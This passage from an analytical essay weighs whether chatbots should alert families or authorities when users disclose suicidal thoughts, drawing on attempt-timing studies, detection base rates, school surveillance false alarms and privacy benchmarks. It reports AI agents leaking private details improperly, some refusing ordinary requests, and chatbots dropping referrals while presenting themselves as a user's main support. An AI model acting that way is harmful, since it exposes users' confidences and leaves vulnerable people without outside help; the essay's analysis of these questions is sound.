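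*The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues, 2009) found even shorter times among 82 patients at a hospital in Innsbruck, Austria, who were interviewed within three days of an attempt. About 74 per cent had acted within ten minutes of deciding, and 48 per cent within ten minutes of the suicidal thought first arising in that episode, though a smaller group had been thinking about it for a day or more. *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters* (Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues) found a median of 30 minutes among patients in India, with the middle half between five minutes and two hours. ScienceAlert reported on a study in which most attempters had thought about suicide for either under five minutes or over three hours.

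All of these numbers come from survivors' memories. Deisenhammer and colleagues warn that patients may play down or exaggerate what happened, and that fatal attempts may unfold differently. The people who moved fastest also seem to have been less intent on dying. In Innsbruck, patients whose crisis lasted longer than ten minutes scored higher on a scale of suicidal intent (17.2 on average, against 13.1). But a quick crisis can still be serious. Everyone in the Houston sample had come close to death, and the fast attempts had caused injuries about as severe as the slow ones.

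Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking*, avoided relying on memory by asking people about their thoughts in the moment. For 42 days, 105 adults with recent suicidal thoughts answered short surveys on their phones, some hours apart and some ten minutes apart. Elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. Among people who usually reported no intent, episodes of intent lasted a median of about 1.1 hours. These figures measure how long thoughts lasted, not the time to an attempt, and participants answered only 39 per cent of the surveys on average. Still, they fit the older view that the danger rises and falls within a few hours.

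*The forever decision* (Heesen, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) covers the whole history of people's suicidal thoughts, while the other studies measured only the time between deciding and acting. The researchers interviewed 27 Dutch adults who had attempted suicide in the past year. The participants' suicidal thoughts had typically begun in adolescence, and more than half had made some preparation, such as writing a goodbye letter, long before the attempt, sometimes years before. The researchers conclude that there is "ample opportunity to intervene". This is compatible with the other studies, because a person can live with suicidal thoughts for 15 years and then act within ten minutes of deciding to. The sample was small, and 25 of the 27 were already in psychological care, so it may tell us little about people who confide only in a chatbot.

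None of these studies measured the interval that matters for a disclosure decision, which runs from the message that reveals the danger to the act itself. Call that interval T. Let d be the time the recipient needs to see an alert and reach the person, and r the time that review takes. Skipping review changes the outcome only when

d < T < d + r

Skipping review makes a difference only if the person acts after an instant alert could bring help but before a reviewed one could. Suppose that help takes five minutes to arrive after an alert, that review adds 55 minutes, and that everyone in the Houston sample had written to a chatbot at the moment of deciding. Only an alert that skipped review could have reached the 47 per cent who acted between five minutes and an hour later. Either alert would have been soon enough for the 29 per cent who took more than an hour, and both would have been too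 late for the 24 per cent who acted within five minutes.

That group is large, and it is the best available evidence for premise 1. Faster review would make it much smaller. If review took ten minutes, the group would include only people who acted between five and 15 minutes after writing.

The supposition also favours automation, because many people speak before they decide. About a third of the Houston sample had told someone or left clues beforehand, and those who acted within five minutes had done so about as often as the others. Simon and colleagues thought these people had more likely spoken before deciding than in the final minutes. In Innsbruck, 63 of the 82 patients had contact with somebody during the crisis, usually a partner, relative or friend, and 16 of them said they wished to die. An earlier message gives a reviewer more time, and it gives any reader, human or software, less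 reason to think the danger is immediate.

The recipient's delay in reading a disclosure can matter more than the reviewer's delay in approving it. The girl's mother is asleep and probably won't see a text sent at 11.41 until morning, in which case skipping the hour of review gains nothing. A phone call might wake her, but it might also wake her partner.

### How many conversations there are

Most arguments about volume rest on a figure from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that one message in 2,000 contains an explicit or implicit sign of suicidal thoughts or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the first estimate to 900 million users and got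 1.35 million people a week.

That comes to about 193,000 people a day, or 8,000 an hour. If reviewing each person's conversation takes ten minutes, reviewers would need to read for about 32,000 hours a day. That would require about 7,500 reviewers, each reading for six hours a shift and working five shifts a week. The ten minutes and the six hours are assumptions, and OpenAI says its estimate may change materially as its methods improve. The real workload could be several times larger because, as OpenAI concedes, a detector tuned to miss few real cases will also flag many harmless ones.

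A team of that size is expensive but possible, since social media companies have employed thousands of content moderators. A service needs far fewer reviewers if it alerts only contacts whom users have chosen. OpenAI did not tell NPR how many people have set up Trusted Contact. If one user in a hundred had, and those users were in danger as often as everyone else, about 75 reviewers could read every conversation.

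Volume therefore becomes an obstacle to review only when a service tries to cover everybody, including people who never named a contact. If an adult has named nobody, the software has no friend or relative to tell. It can tell the police or an emergency service, which makes the disclosure a referral or something close to it. Removing the reviewers would then move the backlog to those services, which would need enough staff to answer up to 193,000 calls a day.

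A company can review more cases by hiring more people, but hiring can't shorten a careful ten-minute reading to two minutes. Premise 2 is true for crises that leave only a few minutes, but much less convincing for those that leave an hour.

### The death of Sophie Rottenberg

People who want more disclosure by chatbots point to Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at 29. As her mental health worsened, she had moved in with her parents, who found her a therapist and took her to doctors. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression, but she told her parents she was not at risk. According to her mother, Laura Reiley, the therapist did not know she was suicidal either.

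One woman told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts and later asked it to write a note to her parents. Months after her death, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation on her laptop, many of them with a therapist persona called Harry that she had set up with a prompt shared on Reddit. Scripps News' *Families and lawmakers grapple* reported that her prompt had instructed the chatbot to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals or other outside help. Scripps thought the chatbot had obeyed, but according to the log that NPR read, it disobeyed at least in part. It urged her to see a therapist, draw up a safety plan and call 988, the American crisis line, though nobody knows whether she called.

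The case shows more clearly than most how silence can do harm, because the usual worry about the recipient hardly arises. Two parents who wanted to help were in the same house, and one had professional knowledge of depression, but they lacked the fact they most needed.

This case is weaker evidence for letting software decide. The conversations went on for months, so a reviewer could have taken a day or a week over them and still reached her parents in time for them to talk to her. There was no route from the conversations to another person, and a service can provide one with a human in the loop.

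The case also doesn't show that disclosure would have saved her. She might have talked her parents out of their worry, as she had before. She had asked this chatbot for privacy, so she might have written nothing to one that she knew could tell them. Reiley told Scripps in 2025 that nobody can know whether, without ChatGPT, her daughter would have been more inclined to confide in a person. In 2026 she told NPR that without the chatbot more would probably have spilled over into her daughter's real relationships, and that "she might be alive today". If that is right, perhaps chatbots should push people harder towards others, which they could do without ever disclosing anything.

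The public knows about Rottenberg because she died, which also makes it hard to generalize from her case. OpenAI estimates that over a million people a week say something comparable to ChatGPT, and nearly all of them live. A rule that would have alerted her parents would also have alerted many other people, and news coverage doesn't show what would have followed.

### Watches and cars that call for help

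Software already makes emergency calls that no person has approved. When an Apple Watch with fall detection registers a hard fall, it taps the wearer's wrist and sounds an alarm. If the wearer then lies still for about a minute, a countdown begins, and unless they cancel it, the watch calls the emergency services and sends their location to their chosen contacts. Newer phones do something similar after a severe car crash. Since 2018, new car models in the European Union have had to include eCall, which dials the emergency number when the airbags go off, sends the car's position and opens a voice line to the operator. The European Commission expected it to cut response times in the countryside by about half.

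These systems make mistakes. In the winter after Apple introduced crash detection in 2022, dispatchers near American ski resorts received repeated automatic calls from the phones of skiers who had fallen in the snow and not noticed the countdown. The dispatchers had to follow up on these calls because a skier who doesn't respond is occasionally hurt. Few people concluded that Apple should remove the feature. The false alarms mostly burdened the dispatchers, and the skiers suffered nothing worse than an awkward phone call.

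A countdown suits a watch because a wearer who can cancel the alert is usually all right. A chatbot could also announce that it is about to alert somebody, count down from 60, and send the message unless the user objects, but a user who is able to object may still be in danger. Trusted Contact already gives a similar warning, though a reviewer still has to approve the message.

Cancelling the countdown is much weaker evidence of safety when someone has confided suicidal thoughts. A girl who cancels may be in as much danger as before and want to be left alone, while one who doesn't may have put the phone down and gone to sleep. If cancelling always stops the disclosure, the people most determined to hide will cancel, but if it doesn't, the countdown only tells them that the disclosure is coming.

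The two kinds of call also differ in what they disclose and to whom. A watch reports a fall that has already happened, and its location, to a trained operator who is a stranger. The wearer has confided nothing. A chatbot's alert discloses what the user said in confidence about something that may never happen, often to a person the user has to live with. It may also lack the user's location, the most useful fact in an emergency call, because chatbots often don't have access to it.

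The comparison holds best when a user writes that she has already hurt herself and then stops replying. The harm is under way, as it is after a crash, and her silence is a sign of danger. If she agreed in advance that the service could call an ambulance and share her location, an automatic call is very much like the one from the watch. The premises about time and necessity are strongest here, but it is still unclear whether the software can tell this situation from a joke, a song lyric or a piece of fiction. The girl, by contrast, has described thoughts, is still typing, and has agreed only to having a phone number kept on file.

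### Steps that disclose nothing

People pass over premise 3 more quickly than the others. A chatbot has several options between staying silent and sending an alert. It can ask directly whether the user is thinking of acting tonight. It can offer a crisis line, help the user plan how to stay safe until morning, or help her write a message to someone she trusts and let her decide whether to send it.

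Asking directly is the easiest of these options and perhaps the most valuable, because it also improves any later disclosure. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read Rottenberg's log for NPR, said she would first talk with a suicidal patient about the suicidal thoughts, including what they had been like that day, when the first one came, and what had happened just before. Harry did not do this. In the girl's case, the software could ask whether she means to act tonight and whether there is an adult she would want told. Her answers would settle much of what a reviewer would otherwise have to guess. If she names an aunt and agrees to call her, nobody has to decide whether to override the girl's wishes. She may also reveal what is wrong with the number on file.

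Chatbots now respond well when a user first discloses suicidal thoughts, but erratically after that. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. In each one, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down every suggestion of outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. In all but eight conversations, the chatbot referred the user to outside help in its first reply. These referrals were advice to the user, and no information left the chat. In 73 per cent of first replies, the chatbot also asked about the user's safety.

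The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after the user refused it. Claude Opus 5.5 continued through an average of 0.01 refusals out of ten, so it almost always dropped the subject at once, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through 9.94. However, the Claude models kept asking about the user's safety in nearly every reply, whereas Gemini 3.7 Flash hardly ever asked about it once the subject had changed. The chatbots that stopped recommending outside help soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In all five product lines where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions, the newer one persisted less.

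Chatbots urged users to seek help in 8,818 replies, but asked what was stopping them in only 173 of those, or 2 per cent. That question is central to courses that train lay people in suicide prevention, because someone who fears the cost of treatment needs a different answer from someone who is ashamed.

This weakens premise 3, because nobody can yet say that no lesser step would be enough when the obvious one has hardly been tried. The evidence is limited, since the users were scripted and never softened, and the researchers tested the underlying models without the extra instructions and safety layers that a consumer app may add. On the other side, Nepal and colleagues point out that only a minority of people who see a crisis line's number while searching online about suicide go on to call it, and that people with worse symptoms tend to be less willing to seek help. Some people will keep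 refusing however well a chatbot asks, and some of them will be in danger.

In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, a survey published in November 2026, participants ranked six possible replies to a user who says that part of them wants to kill themselves. Their favourite was to acknowledge the user and then show standard crisis resources. They split over connecting the user to a human immediately, which 21.8 per cent ranked first and 24.8 per cent ranked last. The researchers also scored how far each person preferred resources or a handoff to continued conversation, on a scale from -3 to +3. The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those who had had some, and +0.07 among those with two or more signs of risk. On average, then, people with no recent suicidal thoughts favoured escalation most, and those at greatest risk were indifferent between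 escalation and continued conversation.

Steps short of disclosure can also do harm. In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Miers and Yeh argue that pushing a crisis line at the first mention of distress, or abruptly ending the conversation, can deepen shame and hopelessness. This is an opinion piece against holding AI companies liable, but the claim is plausible, particularly for someone who has already been given the number many times.

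Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, suggested to NPR a step between advice and an alert, in which a trained person could join the conversation and ask the user what is going on. If the chatbot asks the girl first and she agrees, the counsellor learns only what she chooses to share, and her family is not told. The counsellor could ask her about tonight, her mother and the man asleep in the next room, and could then judge much better than a reviewer reading a transcript whether anyone else has to know. Such a service would need counsellors on duty at 11.40 on a school night and the girl's agreement to talk to one.

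## How often an automatic alarm is right

The argument from urgency depends on software recognising real danger accurately enough to act without a reviewer. Sensitivity is the share of real crises that the software flags, and specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves alone. The base rate is the share of all conversations in which the danger is real, and it depends on who uses the software. Together, these three numbers determine the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are correct. Anyone deciding whether to alert a family needs to know this value, and it can be low even when sensitivity and specificity are both high.

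### One million conversations

Suppose a service handles one million conversations, 0.15 per cent of them come from people in a real crisis, and the software that flags them has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent. The 0.15 per cent comes from OpenAI and is only a rough stand-in, because it measures the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal intent, not the share of conversations that involve confirmed danger.

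The million conversations then include 1,500 real crises, of which the software flags 1,350. It also flags 1 per cent of the 998,500 harmless conversations, which adds 9,985 false flags. The positive predictive value is

1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

so about seven flags in eight are wrong. Harmless conversations outnumber crises by more than 600 to one, and 1 per cent of so many is still a lot.

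A more sensitive detector would barely help. Even if it caught every crisis, the share of alarms that are right would rise only to 13 per cent. For half the alarms to be right at the original sensitivity, the software could flag no more than about one in 740 harmless conversations. The setting matters far more than sensitivity. On a crisis line where one caller in five is in danger, 96 per cent of the same software's alarms would be right. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know what population it came from.

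A reviewer who passes 90 per cent of the true flags and 10 per cent of the false ones would leave 1,215 true flags and about 999 false ones, raising the predictive value to about 55 per cent. The reviewer would also dismiss the flags for 135 people in real danger, in addition to the 150 whom the software never flagged. This calculation assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the software's. They may not be, since a conversation that causes the software to err can also mislead a tired reviewer. If so, the reviewer would help less than calculated here.

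### The threshold for disclosing

Whether 12 per cent is good enough depends on what a disclosure does. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, B the benefit of a correct disclosure compared with silence, and C the harm of a wrong one. Disclosing then brings an expected gain of pB and an expected loss of (1 − p)C. It is worth doing when the gain is larger:

pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C / (B + C)

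The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C. If a correct disclosure does nine times as much good as a wrong one does harm, the threshold is 10 per cent, and a detector whose alarms are right one time in eight (12.5 per cent) is above it.

*Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the harms that belong in C for a young person: needless emergency referral, lost privacy, family conflict, coercive intervention, stigma and school discipline. Most of these depend on who receives the information. The weights in this table are invented, and readers can substitute their own.

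| Recipient | B : C | Threshold | Unreviewed flag (12%) | Reviewed flag (55%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own clinician | 19 : 1 | 5% | Disclose | Disclose |
| A parent known to be supportive | 9 : 1 | 10% | Disclose | Disclose |
| A parent about whom the service knows nothing | 3 : 1 | 25% | Stay silent | Disclose |
| Police, where an arrest is possible | 1 : 3 | 75% | Stay silent | Stay silent |

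The rule also means that better detection can't always justify disclosure. If the 15-year-old girl's suicidal thoughts are real but telling her mother would put the girl in more danger, B is negative, and no probability is high enough to justify telling her mother.

Clearing the threshold means only that disclosure is better than silence, so it does not justify skipping review when a service has reviewers. Without review, the service would also disclose the roughly 9,120 flags that reviewers would have dismissed, of which 135, or 1.5 per cent, are real. Leaving aside the delay that review causes, skipping it is justified only if the benefit of one correct disclosure outweighs the harm of about 67 wrong ones.

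Review delays alerts, and some then arrive too late, which strengthens the case for automatic disclosure. If B is nine times C, review would have to lose about 71 per cent of the benefit before automatic disclosure did better. The earlier example with the Houston survivors implies a loss of about 62 per cent, because 55 minutes of review would miss 47 of every 76 people whom an instant alert could reach. That falls a little short, even though the example was generous to automation. But automatic disclosure would do better if B were slightly more than ten times C, and nobody can measure B and C precisely enough to distinguish the two ratios. The arithmetic therefore leaves room for the argument from urgency, but only for recipients who can do little harm if the alarm is false.

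Defenders of automatic alarms have a better reply, which is to automate only the clearest cases. Detection software usually produces a score, and a company can choose how high the score must be to trigger an alarm. A strict setting might catch only 30 per cent of crises but wrongly flag only one harmless conversation in 10,000. Its alarms would be right 82 per cent of the time, which is above every threshold in the table. Everything else could still go to reviewers. The arithmetic is sound, but the proposal depends on the highest scores actually going to people in danger.

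### What detectors find in teenagers' messages

The closest test of such software on private writing is *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026). Adolescents agreed to take part, and an app recorded what they typed on their own phones, including messages and web searches. Trained raters labelled 171,468 entries from 22 participants aged 13 to 18, all from groups at elevated risk of suicide, and found 749 entries related to suicide, a base rate of 0.44 per cent.

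The researchers built a word list that included teenage slang and abbreviations. It had a recall (another name for sensitivity) of 0.86 and a precision (positive predictive value) of 0.57. At those rates, it found about 644 of the 749 entries and raised nearly 500 false flags. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model given a few examples but no special training, had the same recall but a precision of only 0.36, so it found about as many of those entries but raised more than twice as many false flags.

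Both had a specificity above 98 per cent, so the gap between 0.57 and 0.36 comes from differences of a fraction of a percentage point in how often they flagged harmless entries. As expected, the word list did worse where suicide-related entries were rarer. Among 30 younger participants at lower risk, raters found only 34 such entries in 54,221, or 0.06 per cent, and the list's F1 score, which combines recall and precision, fell from 0.68 to 0.40. If the list kept its original error rates on a service with a base rate of 0.15 per cent, about 31 per cent of its alarms would be right.

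In these figures, a flag is correct if the entry has anything to do with suicide, which is a loose standard. Staff then read all 8,247 entries that the list had flagged in one of the cohorts. Just over half concerned suicide. Of those, an estimated 20.2 per cent were jokes or exaggeration, and only 14.5 per cent sincerely expressed the writer's own current, active suicidal thoughts or behaviour. This suggests that about one flag in 13 marked such thoughts or behaviour and might have justified waking a parent.

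Bloom and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini to pick out the sincere, current, first-person entries from the flagged ones. It found 65 per cent of them, and 34 per cent of its picks were right. It had trouble telling a complaint about a missed bus that ended in "kms" (kill myself) from a message whose writer was thinking about "kms". The distinction matters because teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour joked about suicide no more often than the others, but their odds of making sincere statements of current, active suicidal thoughts were about three times as high.

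GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and current models are much more capable, so its results don't show how well the best software can do. Research on young people's records has been slow to catch up. *Assisting Screening of Adolescent Depression With Large Language Models as Symptom Detectors* (Ignashina, Bondaronek and colleagues, October 2026) tested three models that were also from 2024 or earlier, using them to find 16 types of depressive symptom in 85 clinical notes about 22 patients aged 15 to 17. Llama 3, by far the largest model, had the highest recall, 0.90, but overgeneralised. The much smaller FLAN-T5 had the best precision, 0.78. All three beat a simple word search by a wide margin, the reverse of what Bloom and colleagues found with their specially built list. The sample is small, and the notes describe depression in clinicians' words, which are easier to interpret than teenagers'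 slang. Still, both studies suggest that fitting the tool to the task can matter as much as the size of the model.

A stronger model would probably handle the missed bus example correctly, especially if it could see the whole conversation. Bloom and colleagues recorded only what each participant typed, not the replies, whereas a chatbot has both sides of the conversation and can ask follow-up questions.

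### Language and acts

Even a detector that never misread a sentence would not be predicting what the writer is about to do. Bloom and colleagues write that nobody yet knows which kinds of suicidal language, if any, signal short-term danger. Some people in crisis may not type anything about suicide, and someone who jokes about it may sometimes be at risk. Nearly all people who tell a chatbot about suicidal plans survive.

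The probability in the threshold rule must therefore be the probability of the harm that the disclosure is meant to prevent. If the girl had a clinician, sincere suicidal thoughts would be enough reason to tell them, because a clinician can help with those whether or not she is in danger tonight. To send an ambulance, the service needs some reason to believe that she may act before morning. Her messages make it almost certain that she is having suicidal thoughts but give little evidence about whether she will act tonight. When a company reports one accuracy figure for "crisis detection", it leaves out whether its software detects suicidal thoughts or immediate danger.

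Nearly a dozen American states now require operators of companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and direct users to crisis services, and several require "evidence-based methods", according to Hanson in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*. Hanson knows of no highly accurate method that works at scale for predicting a person's intent outside strict clinical settings. The article describes a test in which a user wrote of wondering about death lately, but not how or when it would happen. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. These laws require referral to help, which discloses nothing, so a false alarm does the user little harm. The same error rates would be much harder to defend if the laws required a call to a parent.

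Clinicians face the same base rates, and there is little reason to treat their judgement as a gold standard. Their own professional bodies argued this about violence in *Tarasoff*. For suicide, *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk* cites a study of eight American health systems in which nearly 80 per cent of adolescents who died by suicide had received health care in the previous year. Nearly half had been to an emergency department, but only 32 per cent had a visit with a mental health diagnosis. Clinicians had therefore seen almost half of these adolescents without recording one.

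Those figures cover misses but not false alarms, and a clinician who recorded no diagnosis may still have suspected something. A fair comparison would give clinicians and software the same conversations and then follow the people who wrote them. The clinicians who labelled entries for Bloom and colleagues reported that they often could not identify real intent without more context, even among serious statements. A reviewer at a chatbot company may have much the same difficulty.

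Li and colleagues conclude that a model's output alone should not trigger an emergency dispatch or a compulsory notice to a carer. They found no published trial that had followed such a system in use with adolescents and measured how quickly alerts led to action, whether the response was proportionate, or what happened to the young person. This lack of evidence is a reason to wait for trials, but it would not support a permanent ban if a trial showed that unreviewed alerts did more good than harm.

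### School monitoring software

For years, American schools have used software that scans what students write and search for on school accounts and devices, often around the clock. *Why does my boyfriend hit me?* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) describes how alerts work at Gaggle, whose software covers about six million students in some 1,500 districts. An algorithm flags possible signs of self-harm, violence or bullying and sends a screenshot to the company's reviewers. If they think the matter may be serious, Gaggle alerts the school, and if the danger looks imminent, it phones school officials. In the rare cases when nobody answers, it may ask the police to check on the student.

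Not every company uses reviewers. O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies. All 14 automated their flags, six reported having a human review team, and two said they contact the police as needed after hours. They list Gaggle among the companies without reviewers, but Bryan and Lurye report that Gaggle uses them. Bryan and Lurye's account is more detailed and probably right, since a company's website can easily leave out human review.

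Companies rarely publish how often their alerts are wrong, so the best figures come from schools that keep their own records. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them non-issues, including over 200 from homework. One batch of alerts led the school to summon a photography class over suspected nudity, but there was none. The district later changed its settings to reduce false alerts.

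If Gaggle's staff had vetted those alerts, the positive predictive value was little more than a third even after human review, well below the 55 per cent in the worked example. The comparison is loose, because the alerts covered much besides suicide and the officials used their own judgment about what was a "non-issue". A third may be good enough for a counsellor to speak privately with a student, but it is poor grounds for calling the police. Nobody can calculate the software's sensitivity, because no school learns about the students it missed.

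Some systems flag a large share of students or send a very large number of alerts. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle sent alerts about nearly 2,200 students in a year, a tenth of the district's enrolment. At the district's arts school it flagged about one in four students, including one who had written a short story with a mildly violent scene. New Franklin, a Missouri district with about 400 students, has received hundreds of thousands of alerts since 2022 from a free program called Bark, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. That is several hundred per student, far too many for anyone to treat as warnings. Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024), citing a New York Times report, describes an administrator elsewhere in Missouri who arrived at work to find 26 alerts about students who had been researching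 suicide for a class.

### Police visits and involuntary examinations

The same newspaper report describes a false alarm that brought three police officers to a family's home at night. They asked to see the 17-year-old daughter, whom monitoring software had flagged as being at urgent risk of self-harm. Her parents woke her and brought her downstairs, and within minutes the officers established that the flagged words came from a poem she had written years before. Her mother called it "one of the worst experiences of her life", according to the passage of the report quoted in Techdirt's *Always-On School Surveillance Tech Is Sending Cops To Deal With At-Risk Students*.

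In Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 students, officers told the school board that their safety programme had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts, under the Baker Act, a state law that lets authorities have people examined against their will if they pose a danger to themselves or others. An involuntary examination shows that someone took the alert seriously, not that the alert was correct. Sam Boyd, a lawyer with the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember the experience as traumatic rather than helpful. For those children, even a correct alert may have a much smaller B than its designers assumed.

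A false alarm harmed a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee because it reached the police. Her friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged the joke, and the police arrested her before the morning was over. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her and didn't let her speak to her parents until the next day. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Tennessee requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said he wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". If the alert had gone only to a teacher, it would probably have led to an unpleasant conversation instead.

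### Reported benefits

Schools also report rescues, some of them hard to dismiss. Tracy Clements, a counsellor in Neosho, Missouri, doubted the software until it alerted her that a student had searched for a fatal dose of a medicine. She could not reach the parents, so she drove to the house, where she saw pills and a glass of water on the kitchen table. NextDraft's *Talking Out of School* quotes a New York Times account of a girl who texted a friend at night that she planned to overdose. The alert went to the school's head counsellor, who passed it to the police. They found the girl had already taken pills and rushed her to hospital. Bryan and Lurye describe a student, possibly a victim of trafficking, who wrote messages knowing that the software would alert staff to them.

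Speed clearly mattered in the two overdose cases, and in both a counsellor received the alert and chose what to do next. The cases are good evidence for fast detection and for having someone awake to answer, but weaker evidence for letting software contact a family or the police directly.

Neosho averaged two student suicides a year before 2020, when it adopted GoGuardian Beacon, a program that screens for suicide risk. It had none in the next four years, and the company credits its own efforts. If the old rate had continued and the deaths were unrelated, the chance of four years without a suicide would be about 1 in 3,000, so something probably changed. But suicides in a small town are often related, districts tend to buy such software after their worst years, and Neosho had also built up a community-wide prevention programme. Clements herself does not give the software full credit.

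*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* makes a broader comparison, between 65 counties with sustained use of Beacon and 1,236 others. Youth suicide rates were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 they were 26.4 per cent lower in the counties that used the software. This is the strongest statistical evidence in the software's favour, and an effect even a quarter as large would justify many false alarms. But county totals cannot show whether Beacon had flagged the young people who survived. Counties that buy the software and keep it may also spend more on counsellors. GoGuardian acknowledges that the researchers drew no causal conclusion. GoGuardian (2025) also announced that Beacon had protected an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm, but that estimate depends on knowing what those students would otherwise have done.

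In 2023 RAND, an American research organisation, found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks from such monitoring. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the report, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts will not prevent suicides in schools that have too few counsellors to respond. Vancouver's latest three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, about as much as employing one more counsellor.

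## Whether a language model can judge when to tell

A language model that recognised every real crisis would still be unable to judge whom to tell. It might correctly detect from a 15-year-old girl's messages that she is thinking of suicide. But to decide whether to disclose this, it would also have to predict what a particular recipient would do with the information, and her messages contain very little evidence about that.

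To decide whether to tell, a model needs context, some of it from outside the conversation, such as the fact that the girl entered her mother's number before the partner moved in. It also needs to estimate how the recipient will react and consider what else could be done. Often it needs to ask further questions too, because the girl knows things about her home that aren't in any transcript. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon describe a dispute among ethicists about this step. Some want therapists to explore the issue with the patient before breaking a confidence, while others fear the delay when a life is at stake. The dispute mostly doesn't apply to a chatbot, because it can ask within seconds.

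### Distress spread over a conversation

Models vary widely in how well they connect scattered facts. For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) worked with three community mental health support workers on nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. In each scenario, a user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as cooking or replying to a friend, and mentions five worrying details, none of which amounts to a crisis alone. The researchers either put the details in one message or spread them across the conversation, then compared the model's reply with the one the support workers wanted.

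GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met the standard in 26 to 59 per cent of conversations when the details appeared together, but in only 3 to 6 per cent when they were spread out. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did so in 68 to 97 per cent and 59 to 87 per cent. The desired replies ranged from suggesting support to pausing the task, and none involved telling anyone outside the chat. But a model that fails to connect the details is unlikely to detect, for example, that a man who hits a girl has access to the phone it is about to text.

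### Tests of information norms

Since 2024, researchers have tested whether models share information in keeping with contextual integrity. In ConfAIde, an early test, GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39 per cent of the time. PrivacyLens, from the same year, gave models access to a user's files and had them carry out tasks such as writing a message. GPT-4 leaked sensitive details in about 26 per cent of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39 per cent, even when instructed to protect privacy. Models did better when researchers asked them whether a disclosure would be proper. A model's ability to state a norm is therefore weak evidence that it will follow that norm while doing another task.

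Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, made the task harder by giving models much more to keep track of. They invented ten people, each with about 147 remembered facts, and had models write messages for them to recipients such as a landlord, a doctor or a loan officer. The same fact could be necessary in one message and improper in another. A model scored a violation on a fact if it revealed it even once where it should not have, across all the tasks and five attempts at each. If p is the chance of a leak in one attempt, the chance of at least one leak in n attempts is

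1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

so a 5 per cent chance grows to about 23 per cent over five attempts. GPT-4o violated the norms for 14.8 per cent of facts, GPT-5 for 25.1 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4 for 44.4 per cent and Qwen-3 32B for 69.1 per cent. On a single task attempted once, GPT-5's figure was only 0.1 per cent. The larger numbers suit a system that will make the same kind of decision many times and can't take any of them back, but they say little about how often one decision goes wrong.

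For alerts, the kind of mistakes models make matters more than the total number. Models usually found the right subject but failed to separate the necessary details from the rest. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office most of the financial facts it needed, along with some it should not have received. An alert to the girl's mother requires the same separation, because the suicidal thoughts and the hitting are in the same conversation and both concern the girl's safety. Telling GPT-5 to be more careful made it share less of everything, including what the recipient needed. Letting a model reason before it answered worked better in a comparison of two Qwen models, reducing violations while keeping almost all the useful content.

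More recent agents, which can act across a user's email, calendar and other applications, don't all face this trade-off to the same degree. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, gave 15 agents 117 ordinary requests, such as sending a colleague the office shopping list when personal items were on the same list. Some of the scenarios tested whether the agent adjusted what it shared to the person receiving it. Twelve of the 15 leaked in more than half of the scenarios. These are five of them:

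| Agent | Included what was needed | Leaked something improper | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 52.1% | 60.7% | 6.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.6% | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% |

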